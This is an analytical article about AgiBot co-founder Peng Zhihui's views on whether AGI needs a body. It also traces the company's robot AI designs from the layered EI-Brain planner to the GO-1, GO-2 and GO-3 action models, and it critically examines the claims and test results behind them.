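# Peng Zhihui on embodied AGI and the path from language models to robots

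## Peng Zhihui and the argument that AGI needs a body

Peng Zhihui (彭志辉) is a Chinese engineer and video maker, and the co-founder, president and chief technology officer of AgiBot (智元, Zhiyuan), a Shanghai company that makes humanoid robots and the AI that runs them. He was born in 1993 and comes from Jiangxi province (Xinhua, *Profile*, 2026). He studied biomedical engineering, won dozens of electronics contests, and joined the phone maker OPPO as an algorithm engineer in 2018 (Lam and Ngo, *Meet Peng Zhihui, the 32-year-old mind behind Agibot, China’s rising robotics star*, 2025). Two years later he moved to Huawei under its "Genius Youth" recruitment programme, at 2 million yuan a year. He built machines after hours, including a self-driving bicycle, and filmed them for the video site Bilibili under the name Zhihuijun (稚晖君). His 2021 film of a home-made robot arm drew 2.5 million views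 in a day. He left Huawei at the end of December 2022 (Zou, *First Robot by Agibot has a Cost of Less Than $27,400*, 2023) and co-founded AgiBot the following February. The company finished its 20,000th robot in September 2026 (Gasgoo, *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue*, 2026).

AgiBot's business combines two lines of research that long had little to do with each other. One produced large language models (LLMs), such as the familiar ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Multimodal models also take in images, sound or video. The other line of research is robotics. Its AI-driven form is usually called 具身智能 in Chinese, or embodied intelligence, which means AI that senses and acts through a physical body. Some researchers also apply the term to simulated bodies.

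Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of tasks people can do. People who use the term disagree about whether that range includes physical tasks, such as laundry, or only those a person could do at a keyboard. Much of the argument over whether AGI needs a body depends on which definition they use.

### What "AGI needs a body" can mean

The slogan covers at least three claims, and settling each would take quite different evidence. The first, about minds, is that nothing can be generally intelligent without a body, because general thinking depends on having one. The second, about learning, is that a mind might run on a server but can only become general by handling, dropping and bumping into things. The third, about work, is that an AI that cannot cook a meal or tighten a screw is not yet general, or at least not yet generally useful, however well it writes.

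*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023), a short essay by two researchers in Singapore, makes good, concise arguments for all of them. Its argument about minds begins with planning. To plan a feasible route across a building, a system has to understand what is feasible for the body that will make the trip, including how much headroom it needs and whether the floor can bear its weight. An AI in a child-sized robot and an AI in a truck-sized robot would reach the same goal by different means. Tan and Jaiswal therefore argue that even abstract planning has to take the body into account to be general.

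Tan and Jaiswal reject the objection that AGI should cover only high-level learning, planning and reasoning, with walking and grasping left to roboticists. They argue that the same reasoning would also exclude vision and language, leaving only the symbol manipulation of early AI research. Decades of that research showed how much of the difficulty such abstractions leave out.

That is a fair point about where to draw the line around intelligence. The route-planning example, though, proves less than they want from it. A planner needs to know how tall the robot is and how strong the floor is, and somebody can write both facts down. An architect can design a building for wheelchair users without using a wheelchair. (Architects do get this wrong, and they have bodies of their own to reason from, so the comparison isn't clean.)

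Tan and Jaiswal's argument about learning starts from what text leaves out. "Pork belly can be eaten" is true only if someone has cooked it, if it was clean, if the eater has no allergy or religious objection, and so on. A sentence that included every condition would be unusable. Similarly, they say every explanation of how we know a banana is ripe enough to eat relies in the end on other people having eaten bananas of a similar colour without coming to harm. A model that learns only from text gets people's conclusions about the world without most of the experience behind them.

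This seems right about text. It doesn't follow that the learner needs a body of its own, since in the banana example other people did the eating. Most of what anyone knows about poisonous mushrooms also came from other people's experience. Video, sensor readings and recordings from robots can also give a model that has never moved anything some of what text leaves out. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment includes virtual environments, so by their definition a simulated body might be enough. They also based their argument partly on the failings of the language models of 2023, which invented facts and did poorly on tests of common sense. Such evidence goes out of date quickly, and models without bodies have improved a lot since then.

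Tan and Jaiswal call the claim about work the clearest and "perhaps least interesting". They write that general-purpose robots are probably the most common application that draws people to AGI, and that without a broad range of real-world actions AGI would be "a lot less useful or meaningful". It is hard to disagree, but partly because the claim depends on how AGI is defined. AGI needs a body if the definition includes physical tasks such as laundry, but not if it covers only thinking.

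They also argue that no agreed test for AGI exists, so recognising it will depend on researchers' judgement, and predict that most researchers would hold out until an AI had run a robot successfully for a long time in live, uncontrolled settings. That may be right, but people easily confuse this point with the earlier ones. It concerns what would persuade people, and a system could be general for some time before anyone was persuaded.

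### How common the view is in China

This view is close to an official position in China. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that Chinese scientists and officials back several paths to AGI at once, most recently the embodied one. It contrasts this with the United States and Europe, where many AI scientists and the major companies see LLMs and their multimodal variants as the most promising path.

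Embodied intelligence entered government policy in May 2023, when Beijing's city government listed it among the "new paths" in a notice on general AI. By March 2025 the term was in the premier's annual work report to the National People's Congress, and that October the Communist Party's Central Committee marked the field for accelerated development. Peng received some of this official attention. Lam and Ngo report that he was the youngest participant at a symposium Premier Li Qiang held in Beijing in April 2025.

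The scientists whom Hannas and colleagues quote make different claims about whether AGI needs a body. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University say that large models' lack of physical interaction "has become a bottleneck on the path to AGI", which is the claim about learning. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University similarly says that human intelligence has to learn and decide through contact with the physical environment. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin write that embodied AI is either an essential pathway to AGI or ought to be part of its definition, without saying which. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three paths (models built on big data, embodied models, and emulation of the brain), so he does not treat embodiment as compulsory.

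Hannas and colleagues picked these statements to illustrate a trend, so the statements show that the view is respectable and well funded, but not what share of Chinese researchers hold it. Hannas and colleagues also write that embodiment "per se will not lead automatically to AGI", and they find it hard to determine how much of the Chinese research will speed up AGI and how much will simply yield better robots.

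Embodiment became a major theme of Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2023, at an event hosted by the institute of Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has called "embodied AGI" the next step for language models. Peng presented his first robot in the same city six weeks later. The idea was already in circulation by then, so he could have argued that AGI requires a body if he had wanted to.

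### The August 2023 launch

AgiBot unveiled the Expedition A1 (远征A1) on 18 August 2023. It was 175 cm tall, weighed 53 kg and had 49 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements). The company aimed to keep the robot's cost under 200,000 yuan. The fullest account of Peng's speech is *天才少年稚晖君智元机器人走路进场!AI模型做大脑,目标售价20万以内*, an article by the Chinese AI news outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) that AgiBot reposted on its site.

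Peng began by explaining the company's name, Zhiyuan. *Zhi* (智) stands for wisdom, and *yuan* (元) suggests a human figure, with the character's lower strokes as its two legs. The English name is "AGI + Bot". The name is weak evidence for any theory of intelligence, because the plus sign fits equally well with the view that AGI needs a robot and the view that a robot needs AGI.

Peng then told a joke that was already going round: people want AI to cook, clean, do the washing and take out the rubbish, but instead it chats, paints, writes and composes. He asked how robots can take over housework and paid work so that people have time for poems and paintings. This is clearly the claim about work. It also partly supports the other side, since the joke only works if AI can already write and compose without a body.

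新智元's account also cites Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec: it is relatively easy to make a machine play chess like a master, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. (It is unclear from the article whether the wording is Peng's or the reporter's.) Tan and Jaiswal end their essay with much the same adage. The paradox describes which abilities are harder to build and doesn't show that intelligence needs a body, though it is easy to read it that way. Machines reached master level at chess first, and without bodies, but chess is narrow, so this doesn't refute the view that *general* minds need them. The paradox does support a more practical idea, which suits a robot company, that success with text will not by itself lead to success with housework.

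Peng argued from first principles that a two-legged humanoid is the most general form a robot can take in a human environment. People have built their rooms, equipment and tools around the human body, so a robot with similar proportions can use all of them as they are. He added that a human shape helps with interaction and companionship, and that such a robot could take people's place in dangerous settings. He granted that other shapes have practical value in structured settings.

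AgiBot's A1 departed from the human body plan where the work called for it. Its knees bent backwards because Peng's team judged that, with the limited joints of the time, this left more room to work. Its upper body could sit on wheels, and its hands could be swapped for a screwdriver or a drill. By Lam and Ngo's figures, 731 of the first 1,000 robots that AgiBot counted in January 2025 had two legs and 269 had wheels. The eight robots that AgiBot showed at work in a live broadcast from an electronics factory in June 2026 were Genie G2s, from the company's line of wheeled, two-armed machines. The argument for legs looks strongest in homes and on stairs, but AgiBot's industrial robots have gone first into factories, which have flat floors.

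In any case, the argument is about which body to build and is addressed to people who already want one. Someone could accept all of it and still expect AGI to be developed in a data centre. Peng's call at the same launch for a "WorkGPT" to go with ChatGPT supports this reading, because he credited language models with broad knowledge and reasoning and wanted to put both to physical use. He came closest to describing a general mind in a robot when he closed by hoping for machines like those in science fiction films, which Zou quotes as "intelligent partners with autonomous thinking, and learning abilities". There he expressed an ambition for robots but made no claim about what minds require.

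### What Peng has said since

Peng does not say that AGI requires a body in the reported launch speech, or in the reports of his speeches and interviews from April, June and October 2026. He has posted for years on Bilibili and Weibo, and could have made the claim there. AgiBot came a little closer to it in September 2023, when its website reposted 甲子光年's *具身智能即将为通用机器人补全最后一块拼图* (2023), a trade-press article that calls embodied intelligence an important step towards AGI. Those are not Peng's words, and they do not say that AGI requires a body.

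Peng made the remark that sounds most like the slogan at AgiBot's partner conference on 17 April 2026. He said that without intelligence deeply coupled to its body, "a robot is just a tool, not true embodied intelligence" (quoted in Cheng, *After mass production, Agibot shifts focus to architecture and ecosystem*). Peng was saying that a body needs intelligence. He left open whether intelligence needs a body, so strictly the remark supports none of the three claims.

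Peng supplied the other half of the claim on 29 October 2026, in an interview published as 高 (2026), *AI·具身会客厅｜对话智元联合创始人、总裁兼CTO彭志辉*. He said that a good body without intelligent algorithms is a remote-controlled toy, and that a good model without a reliable body cannot get into real industrial settings. Together, the two halves clearly make the claim about work. 申's *GPT-6 Astra来了，稚晖君为什么说本体越来越重要?* reports the same reasoning from the same day: intelligence has to end up in a dependable body before it can do a job. Peng sells robot bodies, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to look for the argument behind his conclusion.

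Peng comes closest to saying that a mind must learn through a body in his comments on how AI learns. In April he said that data for embodied AI is hard to collect because capturing things like friction and gravity takes real physical interaction. In October he said that general models, which learn mostly from digital material and have no sensors of their own, lack experience of those forces.

Peng's argument is narrower than it first sounds. He listed the gap as one more engineering problem, alongside slow response times and hallucination, and said the industry was already closing it with world models (models that predict what will happen next in an environment). He also told 高 that general models are getting better at physical tasks because developers have added large amounts of embodied data to their training. If that is the reason, a model needs data collected by bodies but doesn't need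 a body itself. His colleague Yao Maoqing, who runs AgiBot's embodied-intelligence business, said in a July 2026 speech that digital AI can be developed with internet data, but physical AI has to gain experience in the real world (董, *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青：先跨过数据、表征与闭环“三堵墙”*).

One of Peng's statements conflicts with the stronger claims that AGI needs a body. At the MWC trade show in Shanghai on 24 June 2026, he said that large models had solved the problem of "understanding the world", while robot bodies were only now crossing the threshold of "reliable execution". 证券时报's *智元彭志辉亮相2026上海MWC 详解具身智能从技术验证到规模化落地核心逻辑* reports the speech. Taken literally, this means that understanding came first and without a body. That is hard to reconcile with what he said four months later about gravity and friction, and the most likely explanation is that he was simplifying for a keynote.

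In the October interview, Peng's case for his company did not depend on whether AGI needs a body. Asked why a robot company should train its own models when general ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were moving into the physical world, he described two possibilities. If general models come to master embodied skills completely, companies will compete to put them to work, and one with good robot bodies will be well placed. If they fall short, developers will still have to train specialised models on data from real robots, which also favours such a company. Someone who believed that general intelligence can only grow in a body would expect one of these outcomes over the other, but Peng did not choose between them.

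## 2023 and 2024: a language model as planner above layers of control

In 2023 Peng wanted a robot's general model to work out what to do and separate software to move the limbs. His slogan at the August launch was that we need not only ChatGPT but also "WorkGPT". 新智元's account of the speech describes no product by that name, so WorkGPT is best read as the goal of building a model that turns an ordinary request into physical work as readily as ChatGPT turns one into text.

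Peng credited large language and image models with two things that robots had lacked. One was prior knowledge. Anyone who wanted an older robot to clear the rubbish off a table had to specify beforehand what counts as rubbish and what a bin is, whereas a pretrained model already has that knowledge. (It has the usual answer, at least. Whether yesterday's newspaper is rubbish depends on whose it is.)

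The other was reasoning in several steps, which AI researchers call chain of thought. In Peng's example, a robot can easily put a blue block on top of a red one, but putting it under the red one is harder because nothing would hold the red block up in the meantime. If both blocks are on the table, the easy answer is to pick up the red block and set it on the blue one, even though the instruction seems to be about moving the blue one. If the red block has to stay in the same spot, the robot must first move it aside, put the blue one there and then stack the red one on top.

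According to 新智元, the robot needs to understand gravity to do this. It needs to know that unsupported things fall, which a model can learn from text. Knowing how hard to squeeze a block so that it doesn't slip is closer to the physical experience that Peng said in October 2026 general models lack. The two statements can be reconciled because, in AgiBot's 2023 design, the language model chose the moves and other software controlled the grip.

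### EI-Brain and the parcel at the door

AgiBot called that design EI-Brain, short for Embodied Intelligence Brain (具身智脑). Its four layers take their names from the nervous system. 新智元 and 甲子光年 describe them roughly as follows.

| Layer | Receives | Decides | Passes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud super-brain | A task too hard for the robot's own model | How to break the task up, using a stronger model and the internet | A plan |
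| Brain, on the robot | A request and its context | What the request means, and which skills to use in what order | A broad instruction, such as "go forward" |
| Cerebellum | That instruction and sensor readings | How to keep balance and where to put the torso, head and fingers | Target movements for the joints |
| Brainstem | Those targets | How hard to drive each motor | Electric current |

The robot calls the cloud only when its on-board model doesn't know enough or doesn't generalise well enough for the task. Neither account explains how the robot would recognise this, which matters because a model that misjudges a task may also misjudge whether it needs help. Putting the cloud at the top still makes sense, because the robot can stand and wait for a late answer from the cloud, whereas a late correction to its balance would make it fall over.

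Peng illustrated the scheme with a request to go and check whether a parcel is at the door. 新智元 lists the actions the brain would schedule: planning a route, opening and closing the door, and grasping and releasing objects.

The brain turns the sentence into a plan, perhaps to walk to the door, grasp the handle, open the door, look outside, close it, and come back with an answer. It also has to decide whether "see whether there's a parcel" means "bring it in". Language models are well suited to this because it depends on what people usually want. The brain then calls the skills one at a time.

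For "open the door", the cerebellum computes where the hand should go and how to shift the robot's weight as the door swings, so that the robot doesn't pull itself over. AgiBot's engineers had gone through three versions of their motion-control software in six months. By the launch they were using nonlinear model predictive control, a method that computes the next short stretch of movement from a physical model of the robot, carries out the first part and then recomputes. They were also developing controllers that learn by trial and error.

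The brainstem receives a stream of targets for individual joints. Suppose the wrist has to turn 40 degrees to work the door handle and has turned 10 so far. Peng named three control loops for each motor, which are usually nested. The position loop converts the remaining 30 degrees into a target speed. The speed loop compares that target with the measured speed and sets a target for the motor's turning force, and therefore for its current. The current loop adjusts the voltage until that current flows. All three repeat many times a second until the wrist has turned far enough, and nothing at this level represents the door or the parcel.

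甲子光年 stresses that the upper and lower layers don't depend on each other. The upper models don't rely on particular robot hardware, and the lower ones don't decide how to complete the whole task. AgiBot could therefore replace the language model without rewriting the motor control, or put the same planner in a robot on wheels. It could also measure the layers separately. The upper layers were judged by how well they handled unfamiliar wording and surroundings, and the lower layers by how often the robot carried out the plan successfully.

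This independence conflicts with Tan and Jaiswal's view that planning depends on the body. A planner without information about the robot's hand can't determine which door handles the hand can turn. EI-Brain partly addresses this by giving the planner a list of things the robot can do. The list covers many cases, but not a door that happens to be stuck. Both accounts describe in detail how instructions pass down to the lower layers, but contain little on how those layers report failures back up.

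### Meta Skills and exponential growth

AgiBot called the items on this list Meta Skills (元操作). Each is a named action that the robot can perform, and the brain can combine them freely but can't add new ones. (新智元 has 语言操作, "language operations", probably a mishearing, since the two terms sound alike in Chinese.) Peng compared the growth of the list to the five levels of automated driving and said that a robot for every setting would not arrive in one step.

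He reportedly went further and claimed that as the library grows, the range of tasks the robot can handle grows exponentially, until it covers every setting. This is 新智元's paraphrase, but 甲子光年 published nearly the same sentence three weeks later, so the wording probably came from AgiBot's own material.

With *n* skills and plans of *k* steps, there are *n*^*k* possible sequences, so twenty skills in five-step plans give 20^5, or 3.2 million. If the plans stay the same length, the number of sequences grows polynomially with the number of skills, not exponentially. Doubling the library to forty skills, for example, multiplies the number of five-step sequences by 32, to 102.4 million. The number does grow exponentially with the length of the plans, because with twenty skills each extra step multiplies it by twenty.

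The claim is literally true if tasks differ only in which skills they use, not in the order. Each new skill then doubles the number of possible combinations, and twenty skills give about a million. But those combinations include using all twenty skills, so the claim still depends on long plans.

Reliability becomes a problem in long plans. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a five-step plan works 77% of the time (0.95^5), a ten-step plan 60%, and a twenty-step plan 36%. For a five-step plan to work 95% of the time, each step has to work about 99% of the time.

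This calculation underestimates the robot's chances when it can retry a failed step, such as missing a handle. If one retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, the chance of success rises to 99.75% for each step and almost 99% for the five-step plan. But the robot has to detect the miss, and some failures, such as dropping a glass, can't be retried. The calculation can also overestimate the robot's chances, because a step can succeed and still make the next one harder. For example, the robot might pick up a jug at an angle that makes it awkward to pour.

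Many of the 3.2 million sequences are useless. Releasing an empty hand five times achieves nothing, and neither does opening a door that is already open. But the count also misses some useful variety, because it treats "grasp the cup" and "grasp the handle" as the same step. Even if only one sequence in a thousand did something a person might want, twenty skills would yield 3,200 tasks, so the basic idea of recombining skills holds up quite well. The claim does not cover whether the robot would do those tasks reliably enough for anyone to want it to do them.

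Figures from 2026 show how much this depends on the setting. In July, Yao Maoqing said that the industry might need 100 million hours of data to raise the basic success rate on common tasks to 70 or 80% (董 reports the speech). At 75% each, five such tasks in a row would all succeed only 24% of the time. On an electronics line at the manufacturer Longcheer (龙旗), 申 reports a success rate of 99.99% over a six-day live broadcast, at an average of 22 seconds per piece, or about one failure in two and a half days of non-stop work. But a robot on that line repeats the same job all day, so its record is weak evidence about skills that a planner combines in a new order.

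### PaLM-E and RT-2

In 2023, robotics researchers were also trying to use large models more directly, and 甲子光年 explains the difference by comparing two Google systems. PaLM-E plans a task but relies on ready-made controllers to turn the plan into motion. RT-2 outputs strings that convert directly into coordinates and rotation angles for the robot. Microsoft's ChatGPT for Robotics worked similarly to PaLM-E, with the language model writing code that called existing robot functions.

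In the parcel example, a system like PaLM-E would choose "grasp the handle" and need a separate grasping skill to carry it out. A system like RT-2 would repeatedly take in the camera image and output the next small movement of the hand, without using a list of named skills. Google DeepMind published RT-2 in July 2023, shortly before AgiBot's launch. *Research Progress on Embodied Intelligent Robots* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how RT-2's developers treated movement as another language, writing robot actions as text and training the model on them together with images and text from the web. RT-2 was an early vision-language-action model (VLA), a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

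甲子光年 reports that RT-2 did far better than the models Google compared it with when objects, backgrounds or surroundings were new. It also managed tasks absent from its robot data that required understanding symbols, reasoning or recognising people. Knowledge from the web had therefore influenced the robot's movements without passing through a skill library, which is much of what Peng wanted from WorkGPT. However, these tasks mostly tested whether the robot understood what to do, and a robot can pass such tests without learning a new kind of movement.

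The direct approach needed a lot of data. Google spent 17 months collecting 130,000 recordings from 13 robots, an effort that 甲子光年 considers beyond the means of most companies. EI-Brain, like PaLM-E, took the other approach, which let the six-month-old AgiBot use the knowledge already in language models and build the physical skills one by one. That looks like a sensible choice for 2023, whether or not the exponential claim is right.

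Three years later, Xu and colleagues describe much the same trade-off. Layered systems need less data, because engineers can train each part separately, and their failures are easier to diagnose. But errors build up from one module to the next, information can arrive late or get lost between planning and execution, and the lower layers don't represent what the task is about. Models that go straight from images to movement avoid these hand-offs, but they need far more data and their decisions are hard to inspect. Xu and colleagues still call the layered design the first choice for commercial products.

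The two approaches can also be combined. AgiBot published its own trained action model, GO-1, in 2025, but 申 reports that in October 2026 Yao Maoqing still put a large model on top as the long-range planner. Below it he put skills learned by VLA models, which the planner calls as tools, and below those the motor control, which runs 100 to 1,000 times a second.

### The G1 to G5 scale

AgiBot presented a scale of robot intelligence at its next big launch, on 18 August 2024 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai's first humanoid robot factory prepares for delivery*, 2024), a year to the day after the first. McKay's *Zhiyuan Robotics Unveils Five New Humanoid Robots, Open-Source Plans* describes the scale most fully. G1 is basic automation. G2 is "generalizable atomic skills", meaning small actions that carry over to new objects and places. G3 is end-to-end task learning, in which the robot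 learns a task as a whole. G5 is an autonomous robot that can handle a wide range of tasks. McKay doesn't describe G4, which presumably lies between learning particular tasks and handling a wide range of them.

McKay credits the scale to AgiBot, as do TMTPOST's *AGIBOT Launches Five New Commercial Humanoid Robots* and its account of the roadmap. Peng spoke at the event, but neither names him as the scale's presenter, so it is safer to credit AgiBot than him.

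Two months later the Shanghai AI industry association issued a standard that also ran from G1 to G5. In Xu and colleagues' summary, G1 robots rely on preset rules or simple perception in limited settings. G2 and G3 robots combine several senses, adapt to change and keep learning from data. G4 and G5 robots have general intelligence, make their own decisions and handle complex tasks. The shared labels, city and timing suggest a connection with AgiBot's scale, but Xu and colleagues don't mention one. Their summary also describes G4 and G5 together, so it can't fill the gap at G4.

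AgiBot's scale mixes two kinds of progress. G1 and G5 describe how much a robot can do by itself, while G2 and G3 come closer to describing how engineers build it. G2 resembles the Meta Skill library, and G3 is nearer to RT-2's approach. A robot with excellent reusable skills would rank below one that has learned a single task end to end, even though the first robot might well be more useful.

Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin's five-level scale, which Xu and colleagues also summarise, avoids most of this by rating robots by what they can do. A level 1 robot reliably completes one well-defined task. A level 2 robot breaks a human instruction into a sequence of simple actions, which is very close to what EI-Brain was meant to do. A level 3 robot can generalise to some extent across tasks and surroundings, a level 4 robot performs robustly on a broad range of unseen tasks, and a level 5 robot meets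 the whole range of everyday human needs. On this scale, a planner with a library of skills is an early step towards embodied AGI.

AgiBot said in 2024 that it had made progress at G2 and G3. McKay's examples are grasping and pose estimation (working out where an object is and which way it is turned) with few or no training examples of the particular case. These skills are useful for picking something up and fit G2 well, but they are a long way from learning a whole task. McKay gives no success rates.

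In October 2026 Peng used a different five-stage scale, for "physical AI". Its first three stages are a usable body, intelligence for particular industries, and a sufficiently general base model. He told Gao that AgiBot was between the second and the third. These stages measure different things from those of the earlier scale, so his answer does not mean that the company had stood still for two years.

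At the 2024 launch, AgiBot also introduced AIDEA, a system for collecting and processing data from robots' interactions, and the Lingxi X1-W, a low-cost robot built for data collection. It promised to release more than a million real-world records by the end of the year, plus tens of millions of simulated ones. AgiBot released the real-world data more or less on time. It opened its AgiBot World dataset at the end of 2024, according to the business news service 中新经纬, and OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) reports over a million recorded movement sequences across 217 tasks.

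That is about 4,600 recordings per task that people have to make. A worker at AgiBot's data centre told 中新经纬 that to record floor cleaning, the worker puts rubbish in different places and uses hand controls to steer the robot's arm-mounted vacuum towards it, which yields a few hundred recordings a day. At 300 a day, a million recordings would take one robot more than 3,300 days, or a hundred robots about a month. A skill library may allow a great many combinations, but each skill in it takes this kind of labour.

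TMTPOST paraphrases Peng as predicting in 2024 that humanoid robots could be in homes within five to eight years, or between 2029 and 2032. "Could be in homes" is a loose standard, which a few hundred enthusiasts who owned robots would arguably meet. By October 2026 he was calling the home the last setting that robots would reach, after factories and businesses. That is compatible with the earlier dates, though it sounds less eager. According to 申, his reasons were that homes have much stricter requirements for safety, generalisation across tasks, long tasks and price. Long tasks are harder because the chance of failure grows with each step. If each step worked 99% of the time, a chore of twenty steps would still fail almost one time in five.

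## 2025 and 2026: trained action models, world models and data from working robots

In 2023 Peng expected robots to become more general as their library of skills grew. By 2026 he hoped to get that generality from large models that learn to produce the movements themselves. He explained the change in an interview on 30 March 2026, the day AgiBot announced its 10,000th robot. The interview appears in Wallstreetcn's *Agibot Pulls Ahead of Musk This Time* (2026).

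Peng attributed the popularity of humanoid robots to progress in large models rather than any sudden breakthrough in robot bodies. Early robot brains used techniques such as ACT, a small model that copies demonstrated movements, and he described these as mostly motion prediction. Researchers and companies had since switched to VLA models, attracted, he said, by the scaling law. Language models have improved fairly predictably as developers have added parameters, data and computing power, and roboticists are "hoping to let the general intelligence of robots emerge" in the same way.

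He also expected world models to become very important. Peng wants robots to imagine the consequences of an action before they take it, as people do, an ability he called counterfactual reasoning.

When the interviewer asked how far robots were from a "digital life entity", Peng said it would come faster than some people imagine, but that general intelligence, understanding of the world and long-term decisions were all at a relatively early stage. He was less cautious at MWC three months later, when he said large models had solved "understanding the world".

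In the interview, Wang Chuang, the senior vice-president who runs AgiBot's general business, was asked whether Chinese robotics was a bubble. He compared it to electric cars, which sold slowly for a decade and then took off, and said he couldn't tell whether robots would need five years, ten or longer. He also said that China would continue to lead the world in embodied intelligence.

### How GO-1 learns from video

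AgiBot released its own action model, GO-1, on 10 March 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *China's AgiBot Debuts Embodied AI Model, Saying It Outperforms Rivals*). Bu, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *AgiBot World Colosseo*. Robot recordings that include motor commands are scarce, while videos of people are plentiful but contain no motor commands. To work around this, they used latent actions and trained the model in three stages.

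The first stage needs only video. An encoder takes two frames, perhaps a hand beside a kettle and then the same hand on its handle, and compresses the change between them into four symbols from a fixed codebook. A decoder receives the earlier frame and the four symbols and has to reconstruct the later frame. It already has the kettle and the table, so the symbols only need to carry what changed. This let the team train on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of people, as well as on robot recordings. (A passing shadow also changes the picture, so the symbols may carry some things that aren't actions.)

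In the second stage, a planner receives an instruction and the views from the robot's head and wrists, but not the later frame. It learns to predict the four symbols that the encoder would have assigned to what happens next. The planner is built on a two-billion-parameter vision-language model that has already learned from web data to recognize objects such as kettles and cups.

The third stage adds an action expert, which turns the plan into motor commands. It starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps, guided by the symbols, the images and the robot's joint positions, until it has a sequence of 30 small movements. The robots' recordings run at 30 steps a second, so the sequence lasts about one second.

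EI-Brain's planner could only pass down skills that engineers had named. GO-1's planner passes down a code that can represent movements nobody has listed, but the code is harder for engineers to read than an instruction such as "grasp the handle".

### What the GO-1 tests found

Bu and colleagues used about 100 robots to collect a million recordings for AgiBot World, totaling 2,976 hours. That averages 10.7 seconds per recording, although they describe a typical recording as about 30 seconds long. Perhaps the two figures refer to different things, such as sub-steps and whole tasks.

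The team tested GO-1 on five tasks, including pouring water and folding shorts, with 30 attempts at each. They changed the setup or added distractions in 20 of the 30. Bu and colleagues report average scores of 78 out of 100 for GO-1, 66 for a version without the latent planner, and 46 for RDT, an earlier model that they trained on the same data. The planner therefore accounts for 12 points of GO-1's 32-point lead over RDT, and the rest of the design accounts for the other 20.

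The paper's abstract describes results like these as success rates, but the scoring gives partial credit. A robot that lifts the kettle but misses the cup still gets some points. The 78% score therefore means that at most 78% of attempts fully succeeded, and the share may have been much lower. The robots also had extra training on demonstrations of the tasks.

To test the dataset, the team trained RDT on AgiBot World and, separately, on Open X-Embodiment, an older collection pooled from many kinds of robot. RDT scored 0.77 in familiar settings and 0.67 in changed ones after training on AgiBot World, compared with 0.47 and 0.38 after training on Open X-Embodiment. Even training on a 236-hour portion of AgiBot World gave better results than training on roughly 2,000 hours of the older data. Bu and colleagues credit the quality of the data, but the test tasks came from AgiBot World, which probably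 helped too.

The scaling result matters most for Peng's hope. Performance rose as the number of recordings grew from 9,200 to a million, following a power law with a correlation of 0.97. But the team compared only three dataset sizes, and three unrelated points would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in six.

Robot tests are also noisy. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025) says that the same model can get quite different success rates in the morning and the afternoon because the light has changed, and gives the example of 5% noise hiding a 2% improvement. A gain of 12 points over 150 attempts is probably real, but many smaller gains in this field may not be.

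### GO-2 and GO-3

AgiBot released GO-2 on 9 April 2026, according to The Robot Report's *AGIBOT releases GO-2 foundation model for embodied AI* (2026). In its own announcement, *The Unity of Reasoning and Action*, the company acknowledges that GO-1 needed a successor because its robots did not always follow their own plans. The part of a VLA model that controls movement can learn to bypass the plan and react directly to the camera image, and small departures from the plan then add up over a long task.

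In GO-2, a slow module first produces a rough sequence of intended movements, which AgiBot calls an action chain of thought. A faster module follows this sequence while correcting for what the cameras show. During training, the fast module also gets plans that are only approximately right, so that it learns to follow a plan without copying its mistakes. This design looks a lot like the brain and cerebellum of 2023, except that AgiBot trains the two parts to fit each other.

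AgiBot reports that GO-2 had an average success rate of 98.5% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and 86.6% on a version with added disturbances. The model scored 47.4 on VLABench, which tests unfamiliar categories and textures. The tests use different scales, but GO-2 has more trouble with unfamiliar things.

Cheng reports that at the partner conference that month, AgiBot promised GO-3 for the third quarter, with a built-in world model and tens to hundreds of times as much data as GO-2. Yao Maoqing released a preview version, GO-3 Preview, on 29 October, about a month late, and AgiBot promised to open-source it fully by the end of 2026 (东方财富网's *智元发布最新具身基座模型GO-3 Preview 将于2026年底开源* (2026)).

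GO-3 Preview does roughly what Peng said in March he wanted from world models. 36氪's *部署态加速，智元要打通物理AI全链路* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can identify the need to pick up a cup but can't predict that it will knock over whatever stands beside it. GO-3 Preview takes in the camera views and the instruction, works through several possible outcomes internally, and acts on the most promising one. AgiBot had already worked on this kind of prediction. In *Genie Envisioner*, Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a model that generates video of what the robot's cameras would see, and used the model's internal features to produce movements.

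The preview also provides better evidence on scaling. On 100 tasks involving 20 types of skill, without task-specific training, average success rose from 13.4% to 56.4% as AgiBot added data. In a separate experiment with larger models, it rose from 56.2% to 73.2%. These figures come from 上观新闻's *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业”* (2026), which doesn't give the amounts of data or the sizes of the models, so readers can't tell how much more of either the last few points required. The results support Peng's hope that scale helps, though the best version still failed more than one attempt in four.

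Robots can also improve after delivery. In a Shanghai convenience store, a G2 robot packed cooked food, fetched goods and restocked shelves using Genie Master, software that tracks a long task, checks each result and resumes after an interruption. The 2023 accounts of EI-Brain included little about this kind of feedback from failed steps. 上观新闻 reports that the share of task sequences the robot completed rose from 28.6% on the first day to a steady 85.7% after the fifth. The improvement is large, but those figures are two sevenths and six sevenths, so each could rest on as few as seven attempts, and I wouldn't put much weight on the decimals.

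### One Body, Three Intelligences

GO-2 and GO-3 belong to one part of a scheme that AgiBot calls One Body, Three Intelligences. The body is the robot itself. Motion intelligence keeps it balanced and moving, interaction intelligence handles conversation, and task intelligence carries out the work. AgiBot's April 2026 release calls the last of these "manipulation", which is narrower. In March Peng called the scheme the company's core barrier against competitors and argued that a robot in a real workplace needs all of these parts at once.

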